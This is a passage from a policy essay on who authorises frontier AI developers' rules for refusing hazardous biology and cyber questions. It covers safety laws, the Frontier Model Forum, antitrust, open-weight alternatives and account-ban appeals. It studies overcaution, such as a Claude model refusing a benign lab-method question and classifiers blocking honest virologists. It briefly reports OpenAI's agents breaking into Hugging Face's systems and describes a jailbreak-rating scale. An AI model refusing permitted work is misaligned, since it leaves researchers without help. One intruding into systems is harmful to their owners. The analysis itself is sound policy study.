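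Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the testing framework on 3 August without releasing the document, the measures it uses or a start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Buchanan and Keohane count persistent secrecy as evidence against an institution, and here even the terms on which a public body works with private firms are secret.

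The order does not mention biology, but officials may still influence which biologists get the strongest models. The Greek news site enikos.gr reported that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. That statement does not make clear whether officials approve names, comment on them or are only told about them.

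Officials did authorise users directly for four days in June, while the Commerce Department's export order was in force and the department's second letter listed the organisations that could have Mythos 5. Anyone could at least trace that decision to a named public official. Informal coordination is harder to challenge. If Anthropic turns a laboratory away after US officials privately advise it to, the laboratory may not learn who was responsible, and American voters cannot judge a decision they don't know their government influenced.

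### What the safety laws require

Legislators have begun to give developers duties, which could supply the missing authorisation more openly.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What officials can do about a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general models | Test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Demand stronger safeguards, fine the firm up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market |
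| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Keep internal controls and a team to check them, work with an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee | Nothing, since the accord is voluntary |

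Illinois's SB 315 also requires a safety framework. None of these instruments lists questions that a model must refuse. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, comes closest. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyber attacks, and it gives filters, trained refusals and access for vetted users as examples of safeguards. The developer chooses among them and sets its own levels of acceptable risk, which it must explain to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

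A developer in California could therefore publish a framework that blocks nearly all biology questions, or one that blocks only explicit requests for help with weapons, and comply with SB 53 as long as it does what it promised. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban.

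A defender of the firms can fairly reply that legislators often set a duty and leave the details to companies. A law may require a factory to protect its workers without listing every machine that needs a guard, and the owner doesn't need a separate mandate to install one. Likewise, a developer that blocks hazardous biology in Europe is carrying out a duty set by elected legislators. This gives the block a real but weak mandate within the EU, where the Commission can correct a developer that does too little.

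However, all these laws threaten a developer whose model is too dangerous, and none penalises it for blocking too much. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage that a model helps to cause, so it does not count the harm from a vaccine delayed because a classifier blocked its designers. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to favour blocking. A factory owner loses money if a safety guard makes a machine useless, but a developer loses very little when it turns away a few thousand virologists.

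The accord of 29 September adds little public authority to the firms' rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it and promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord names no government auditor and sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

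Anthropic itself has asked for stronger law. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would require the largest developers to engage an independent evaluator who could publish criticisms. It also calls for a way to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. One option is an agency that can fine a developer, stop further releases or restrict a model already in use. To prevent overreach, the framework suggests that the agency might act only on listed violations, including an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger. That would be real oversight, but the listed violations again concern firms that protect too little, and each firm would still write its own hazard rule.

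### What this means in Kenya or Brazil

Suppose a virologist in Nairobi studies Rift Valley fever, a livestock disease that also infects people in Kenya. Fable passes her questions to a weaker model. She learns that American and British scientists tested Fable before its release.

The institutes' expertise can matter to a scientist abroad even though they have no authority over her. A sound finding that the model could help someone spread a virus is as true in Nairobi as in London, and in Raz's terms it helps her to act on reasons she already has. But the finding must be public and relevant to the restriction she faces. Authorisation does not apply abroad in the same way. An American official gives approval on behalf of American voters, and the June order's stated purposes include serving "our global AI dominance". NIST also says that its agreements help the government understand international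 competition in AI. A Kenyan or Brazilian scientist has good reason not to treat a body with those aims as a neutral judge of what she may ask.

Kenya has a small connection to the testers because, unlike Brazil, it was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, along with Britain, the United States, the EU and several others. The members share methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot require a developer to show it a model or change a safeguard. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' July 2026 meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The minister named France, Germany and Canada as middle powers. Britain has also agreed to share testing expertise with Australia, which was still setting up its institute in May (Australian Government's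 *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026)).

Kenya and Brazil each have a vote at the United Nations, where the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members the following February over American objections. The panel can summarise evidence for every government, including those without a testing institute, but it has no right to examine unreleased models, and its reports are not meant to prescribe policy. When Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in September for a single set of global principles, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

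No international body is therefore likely to authorise hazard rules soon. The institutes could help the virologist sooner in a more modest way. AISI has already had non-public access to developers' safeguards, so it could collect ordinary questions from public-health laboratories in Kenya and Brazil, run them through the classifiers and publish the share that each one blocks. The developers would not have to reveal what triggers a block, and the virologist would have an independent measurement of how much the classifiers restrict her.

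## What changes when firms set hazard rules together?

The public institutes test one developer's model at a time, and each developer then decides alone what to refuse. This leaves a gap even if every developer is honest, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. The most lenient developer's judgement therefore matters more than the industry's average.

### Why one careful firm is not enough

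The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in a 2016 paper and called it the *unilateralist's curse*. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally made a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish. Most think it too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the step happens if a single member misjudges it. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does, even if each member is just as careful.

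Suppose five firms each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If *p* is each firm's chance of error and *n* is the number of firms, then:

chance that at least one firm releases it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With these figures the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The 10% is invented, but it allows a comparison of different arrangements.

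| Arrangement | Chance that someone releases the ability |
| --- | --- |
| Five firms decide separately | 41% |
| The same, but one of the five never errs | 34% |
| Five firms share evidence, and each then errs half as often | 23% |
| A majority vote binds all five | 0.9% |
| A majority vote binds all five, but a sixth capable firm stays outside | 11% |

One perfectly careful firm barely changes the outcome, because an attacker it refuses can turn to another firm. The last row shows why Frédéric Joliot's refusal to take part in 1939 was enough to undo the physicists' agreement on secrecy.

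The 41% assumes that the firms' errors are independent and that all five have equally capable models. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance would be 10%. If their errors were independent but only two firms could supply the ability, it would be 19%. The calculation also leaves out commercial pressure, which the paper's well-meaning scientists did not face and which probably pushes a firm's errors towards release.

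Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people who can each act alone give weight to the group's view, for instance by discussing the step first or doing what a majority would do. They also saw that the reverse problem arises when any one member can block an action. If any one of five firms could veto a release by all of them, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless ability dangerous, the chance of a mistaken veto would be 41%.

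### The Frontier Model Forum

American developers already have a body for sharing information, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and a board of members' representatives oversees it. The founders had also planned an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*, but *Our mission* mentions only the members' board.

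Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum also runs workstreams on biology, cyber and nuclear risks, and on the frameworks in which developers set their danger thresholds.

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as people who may be trying to manipulate a model; and worrying abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limited it to members. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress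 Update*, and the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

The same update describes work much closer to a common hazard rule. The Forum had used the agreement to produce documents on emerging practice for answering dual-use prompts in biology and cyber, and datasets for testing models. It promised to tell the public more later in the year. Until then, biologists could not comment on documents about which of their questions a model should answer.

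In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protection for firms that share information and described how a developer might voluntarily brief officials about a new ability. The Forum then published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks, and asked for comments by 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a rater gives each jailbreak separate scores from zero to three for how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it supports, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing models and tools gets zero for added ability, which caps the overall rating.

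A scale like this might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about how serious Fable's jailbreak was. Tom's Hardware found the draft "strikingly similar" to one that Anthropic proposed in July, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new draft. If the Forum adopts it, the industry's scale will resemble Anthropic's.

The Forum's published agreement does not oblige members to refuse a request, lower a threshold or delay a model. Amazon took its findings about Fable to the government even though it was a member.

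xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, nor are most makers of open-weight models. The Forum's definition of a frontier model is fairly generous, since a model qualifies if it outperforms everything that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A firm several months behind the leaders could meet it. But a candidate must also show a proven commitment to safety, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. Governments, universities and users have no seat on the board. The virologist in Nairobi and the gene-therapy researcher in Brazil therefore have no vote, and neither do the officials who regulate their laboratories.

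### What the researcher loses

If Fable's classifier blocks the gene-therapy researcher's question, she can try a rival. Suppose five developers offer equally good models, and each has a one-in-two chance of blocking her question. If they decide independently, the chance that all five block it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all apply one common rule that is no stricter than each firm's own, the chance is 50%, which is 16 times as high.

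Differences between firms' rules have already helped people, such as the vaccine researcher working on Lassa fever who turned to DeepSeek. An attacker can switch models in the same way, and a common rule stops both. The firms could reasonably agree to refuse requests to make a virus spread more easily, since almost no honest user makes them. But a common rule for all of virology would take away honest researchers' main alternative when one model refuses them.

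When firms agree on what to refuse, they decide together what a whole market will offer. This looks much more like regulation, and each firm can no longer say that it controls only its own conduct.

The Forum's defence is that it only shares evidence and leaves each firm to decide. That defence is good for jailbreaks and threats, because a firm that learns of a weakness can fix its own model without asking anyone to refuse more. In the table above, better evidence alone cuts the risk from 41% to 23% and takes no choices away.

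The defence is less convincing for the documents on dual-use prompts. If six companies train and test their classifiers on the same examples, and those examples wrongly mark questions about viral shells as hazardous, all six may block the gene-therapy researcher without agreeing to do so. Sharing evidence reduces errors but makes companies more likely to make the same ones. The Forum could reduce this danger by publishing the categories in its guidance, even if it keeps the test questions private, and asking biologists who don't work for its members to look for harmless requests among those marked hazardous.

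Sharing information about threats raises a similar problem. That information can cover "potential threat actors", and the Forum has not specified in its updates whether members exchange the names of customers they have banned. If they do, a scientist banned by one firm in error could lose access to other firms' models too.

### Competition law

American competition law draws a similar line between sharing evidence and agreeing what to do. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2014 the two federal competition authorities, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says this statement does not necessarily protect an agreement about abilities or release dates, and advises companies to keep their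 decisions independent, as the Forum says its members do.

An agreement to turn away the same customers would be riskier still. In the 1930s American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. They argued that copying was wrong and somebody had to stop it. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC*. It called their guild "an extra-governmental agency" and objected that it had written rules for a whole trade and set up its own tribunals to punish violations. In 1978 the Court also rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

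Neither case involved anything like an epidemic, and a judge might well treat an agreement not to help bioterrorists differently. A broad agreement covering ordinary virology would have a weaker defence. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on cleaning up emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers compete to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones more precisely. Anthropic narrowed its biology block twice in 2026, while rivals were answering some of the questions it refused. If the developers agreed on the width of the block, none would gain customers by narrowing it first.

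The argument in Washington has mostly been about the speed of development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought that the safety talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made much the same complaint.

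Lawyers disagree about whether good intentions would help. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. The courts may decide, because a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

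Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let firms share information about cyber threats, biological threats and a few other dangers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. This seems the right scope for hazard rules too, because firms could exchange evidence but their agreements to refuse the same requests would not be protected. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether the law needed any change.

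### A planned authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further than the Forum. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 and without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), published on a Chinese financial news site, listed the body's likely tasks: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, specifying how firms should carry out their voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The body would also decide which models need evaluation. Its planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, and some people in the industry feared that it would become a barrier to entry.

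Companies have used private safety rules against competitors before. In 1980, an American maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, tried to keep plastic conduit out of an influential private fire-safety code. The company and its allies recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the company was not immune from competition law.

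*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the developers have taken FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, as their model. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, approving its rules and hearing appeals from firms FINRA punishes. The developers also wanted federal oversight at first, but the plan stalled inside the Trump administration.

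Researchers who study private regulation commonly ask who takes part, who monitors and who can complain. The table compares both AI bodies, FINRA and the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, on these points.

| | Who takes part | Who monitors | Who can complain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Nobody, as far as the Forum has described | No published route for users |
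| Planned AI authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; wider membership undecided | Certified auditors, with enforcement powers unsettled | Not yet known |
| FINRA | Brokerage firms that deal with the public | Its own examiners, under the SEC | Customers; punished firms can appeal to the SEC |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Environmental, social and business groups with equal votes | Independent certifiers | People affected by a certified forest |

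Promises may achieve little without monitoring. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies adopted a safety code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspectors or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside it. The planned authority's auditors could prevent a similar result if the authority lets them publish what they find and attaches consequences to those findings.

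Auditors would mostly check that firms block enough. To catch firms that block too much, the authority would need members who are harmed when that happens. The Forest Stewardship Council divides the votes in each of its three groups equally between richer and poorer countries, so that timber buyers in Europe cannot outvote people who live near tropical forests. An AI authority could similarly reserve votes for public-health laboratories. The Nairobi virologist's institute would then have a say in how much of virology the common standard covers, which neither the US Congress nor the Forum offers it.

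## Does the option of open-weight models answer the complaint?

The Nairobi virologist may never get a vote on the developers' common standard, but she can stop using their models. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people can respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, as when a customer buys from a competitor (*exit*), or stay and press for change through complaints, protests or votes (*voice*). AI developers give most users very little voice, but the developers can reply that users don't need much, because anyone can download an open-weight model and ask it instead.

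People usually demand less justification for a rule they can opt out of. Locke thought that someone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to its laws, and is free to go elsewhere. David Hume answered in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving, so staying counts as consent only when leaving is a realistic option.

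Being able to switch to an open-weight model also matters apart from consent, because it limits a refused researcher's loss to the trouble of switching and whatever the other model does worse.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of ability. It estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

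Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The strongest American one, Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate cyber tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI warned against generalizing these results to other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the frontier. It was then the best open model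 on Epoch's cyber index.

An average lag of a few months can hide a large difference on hard tasks. In a comparison that Amazon (2026) published when it launched Ergo, based mostly on its own test runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 89.0 on a test of professional work and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 84.4. But on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, Fable 5.2 completed 70.2% of the tasks, Kimi 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag in general. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's figure, the lag is nearly eight months rather than four.

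The difference is also large for the most dangerous cyber skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested an earlier Kimi model on 41 flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

### What it takes to switch

Few laboratories could run the best open models themselves. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia H200s, data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. Amazon has not specified the hardware Ergo needs, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Under the Commerce Department's November rule, a Brazilian institute might also need an American licence to buy such chips. A laboratory with one good graphics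 card could run smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models of that size trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Most researchers would pay somebody else to host the model. Amazon charges $1 for every million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends to Ergo and $3 for every million that Ergo writes. Customers need an account and a payment card, and some programming skill if they want the model to search the literature or analyse files by itself.

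A hosted model comes with the host's rules, though, and a downloaded one can come with rules too. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, Ergo's licence lets people run, modify and redistribute the model subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy. Amazon can't monitor use on private servers, so it mostly has to trust users there to follow the policy.

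Laboratories that can host an open-weight model gain advantages that closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra do not offer. According to AISI, no data goes back to the developer, and the developer cannot alter or withdraw the copy. A hospital could keep patients' records on its own machines, and the developer could not suddenly block its diagnostic questions by retraining a classifier.

### One question about a laboratory method

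In September 2026 the bioinformatician Bede Constantinides and his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, tested whether open models could replace Claude for a question in their field (Constantinides and Quick, 2026, *Asking open models about molecular biology*). Doctors sometimes look for an infection by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample, most of which is human. Saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open the human cells so that an enzyme can destroy their DNA, leaving mainly microbial DNA. Quick asked each model to research how saponin does this and why it works best in very salty solution.

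Quick wrote the question and also graded the answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 70% | $0.30 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 |
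| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 |

Opus 5.5, the newer and stronger Claude model, refused on biosecurity grounds. All the other models answered, and Quick found their facts very accurate. Those models differed mainly in how well they spotted mistakes in the published studies.

The result is encouraging for researchers who want to leave, but it comes from one question graded by one person. Quick is a good judge because he knows the subject very well, but the two do not report that he graded blind. The open models also beat Opus 5 only at their maximum setting. At the high setting, which Opus 5 used, Kimi K3 tied with it and the other three did worse. DeepSeek's grade moved by 25 points between settings, so a second run might have reordered the table. Explaining a laboratory method is also a much shorter job than the tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about half as well as Fable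 5.2.

### The dilemma

Developers who point to open models as a way out run into a problem:

1. If a good open model will answer the question, the refused researcher loses little, but the refusal also prevents little, because an attacker can ask the same model.
2. If no open model can answer it well, the refusal may prevent a lot, but the researcher has nowhere to go.
3. So the easier it is to leave, the less reason there is for the refusal.

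In the first case, the share of attackers who could not get the same help elsewhere, which is the last term in the earlier formula for harm prevented, falls towards zero. Avoiding complicity would still be a good reason to turn away a declared attacker, but it never justified turning away Quick.

The saponin question belongs to the first case. Refusing to answer it protected nobody, since four open models explained the method for a dollar or less each. Designing a new protein with Mythos 5.1 may well belong to the second case, where a developer cannot defend its block by telling researchers to use Kimi.

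The argument assumes that honest and malicious people can get the same help from the open model, at the same time and with the same ease. There are three ways to challenge that assumption.

### Does the lag buy time?

A refusal that attackers can get around in four months still delays them by four months. AISI calls this gap a preparation time, when defenders with the strongest closed models can act before similar abilities become available to everyone without safeguards. This works well in computer security, where defenders can find and fix flaws in weeks, provided the developer gives them the model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But the window is short. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

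Biological defences take longer. Four months is not enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, and the American rule on screening DNA orders will take full effect only in October 2027. A delay is still useful if an attack would otherwise have happened in that time.

The lag also suggests when each block should end. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 4 November, 148 days later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. That index measures general ability, not skill in biology, where Fable 5 may still be ahead. But a developer that relies on the lag should check periodically whether open models have caught up on the blocked subject, and stop blocking the questions those models answer well.

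### Do attackers find it harder to switch?

Suppose a model refuses 100 attackers and 100,000 honest researchers, and an open model would answer them all equally well. If half of the attackers and 95% of the researchers switch to the open model, the refusals stop 50 attackers and leave 5,000 researchers without an answer, or 100 for each attacker stopped. If 95% of the attackers and half of the researchers switch, the refusals stop five attackers and leave 50,000 researchers without an answer, or 10,000 for each attacker stopped.

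Some evidence suggests that inconvenience deters wrongdoers. In 2009, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting, and found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in only about a quarter of the comparisons. But many burglars are opportunists, whereas someone planning a biological attack has to work on it for months and probably won't be deterred by the minutes it takes to open an account with another model.

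Honest researchers often face more obstacles than attackers in switching to an open-weight model. A hospital may need approval from its lawyers, ethics board and IT department before it sends anything to a new supplier, and its staff may not be allowed to use a Chinese model at all. Developers cannot see what users do after a refusal, so they have little basis for claiming that the obstacles fall mainly on attackers.

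### Open models that lack the knowledge

Developers can also try to build open models that never learn the hazardous material. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI and AISI removed text related to biological threats from the training data for several models. The filtering had little effect on the models' performance in unrelated subjects, and attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training had limited success. But the models could still use hazardous information included in a question. They were also tiny by the standards of 2026, with 6.9 billion parameters, while Ergo is about 160 times as large.

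The strongest open models do not seem to lack hazardous knowledge. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured the model's willingness to answer, not its accuracy, so GLM-5.2 may know less than it appears to. CAISI also noted that people who host an open model can remove its refusals. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model is therefore a more durable protection than training it to refuse.

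If every strong open model lacked hazardous biology, a closed developer's refusals would prevent more harm. But the Nigerian Lassa fever team that turned to DeepSeek would have found that it lacked the knowledge too. Removing the knowledge affects honest and malicious users alike, and restoring it for a vetted laboratory requires retraining the model. Removal suits a narrow category, such as methods for making a virus spread more easily, much better than virology as a whole. It also works only if every maker of strong open models does it, in China as well as America.

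### Moving to another company's rules

In December 2026, switching from Anthropic to the best open model means using a Chinese company's model. Chinese law requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the resulting behavior can persist in a model's parameters wherever it runs. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American comparison models. This would hardly affect answers about saponin, but it could affect the answers an epidemiologist gets about how officials in Wuhan handled the first weeks of Covid-19. By switching, she would have replaced a wide rule about biology with a narrower one and taken on another about politics, with no vote on any of them.

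Using Kimi through an American or Brazilian host at least keeps her questions away from Moonshot. Airbnb runs Chinese models this way, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The same report, from November, describes an American plan to make companies publish which Chinese models they use, to discourage their use. Officials have not yet restricted the models, but a government could limit this option, just as the June order cut off access to Fable.

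Some people want developers to stop releasing open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such defences can stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does.

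European and American open models avoid the Chinese rules but are somewhat less capable. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the French company Mistral had released the weights of its Large 4 model, but that model scores 3.1% on Terminal-Bench Science in Amazon's table. Amazon's Ergo is stronger, but Amazon belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are working on shared guidance for dual-use questions. A biologist who leaves Anthropic for Ergo may therefore eventually face a similar rule.

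The researcher in Shanghai is in a different position, because Anthropic never gave her access and she has no service to leave. She has open models, and most of the best ones are made in China. They may be all she needs for a question like Quick's.

### Who remains to complain

Hirschman's interest in exit began with the Nigerian railways, which kept losing the peanut trade to lorries even on journeys of more than 800 miles. Competition did not improve the trains, though he had expected it to. The customers who cared most about good service moved to the lorries, so managers heard few loud complaints, and they could count on public money to cover the losses.

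Anthropic would lose little revenue if a few thousand microbiologists took their questions to Kimi, because most of its money comes from customers who never ask about viruses. It would also stop receiving the best-informed complaints about the classifier. Its published rate of blocked sessions would fall because fewer biology questions would reach Fable.

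## How could those refused contest the rules?

Microbiologists who keep their accounts can still tell Anthropic or OpenAI that a refusal was wrong. Most ways of doing this send a message to the company, and few require a reply.

### What a refused user can do today

When Fable passes a question to a weaker model, the user sees a notice of the switch. Programmers who call Anthropic's models from their own software learn slightly more, because a refusal usually comes with a category, such as "bio" or "cyber", and a short explanation, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

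When Anthropic's classifier blocks a question before the model has written anything, the company charges for the question if the block falls under "bio" but not if it falls under "cyber". It charges for biology questions to deter people who probe the safeguards at scale, and because it measures few false positives in biology. But that count leaves out dual-use research, so a vaccine designer can be charged for a refusal that Anthropic counts as correct.

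Claude and ChatGPT both have a thumbs-down button. A complaint sent that way may help the company retrain its model, but the user gets no decision on it.

People who lose their accounts have a clearer remedy. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form. The Safeguards team, which also designs the detection systems, then reviews the case. OpenAI also reviews appeals internally. Neither company promises an answer by a particular date. A user claimed in an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, that the company had banned them over one question and then denied their appeal. Another user complained in *Account Deactivated* that OpenAI had rejected their appeal without an explanation.

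Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the numbers of bans and appeals for the first half of 2026. The earlier figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of the same report.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
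| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period, and the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic may have caught more innocent people as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. If only the successful appellants were innocent, the company wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in six months. If people who never appealed had equally good cases, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. The lower figure is probably closer, because spammers can open a new account more easily than they can appeal. Anthropic does not break down the numbers by country or rule broken, so it is unclear how many of the 42,000 accounts belonged to biologists.

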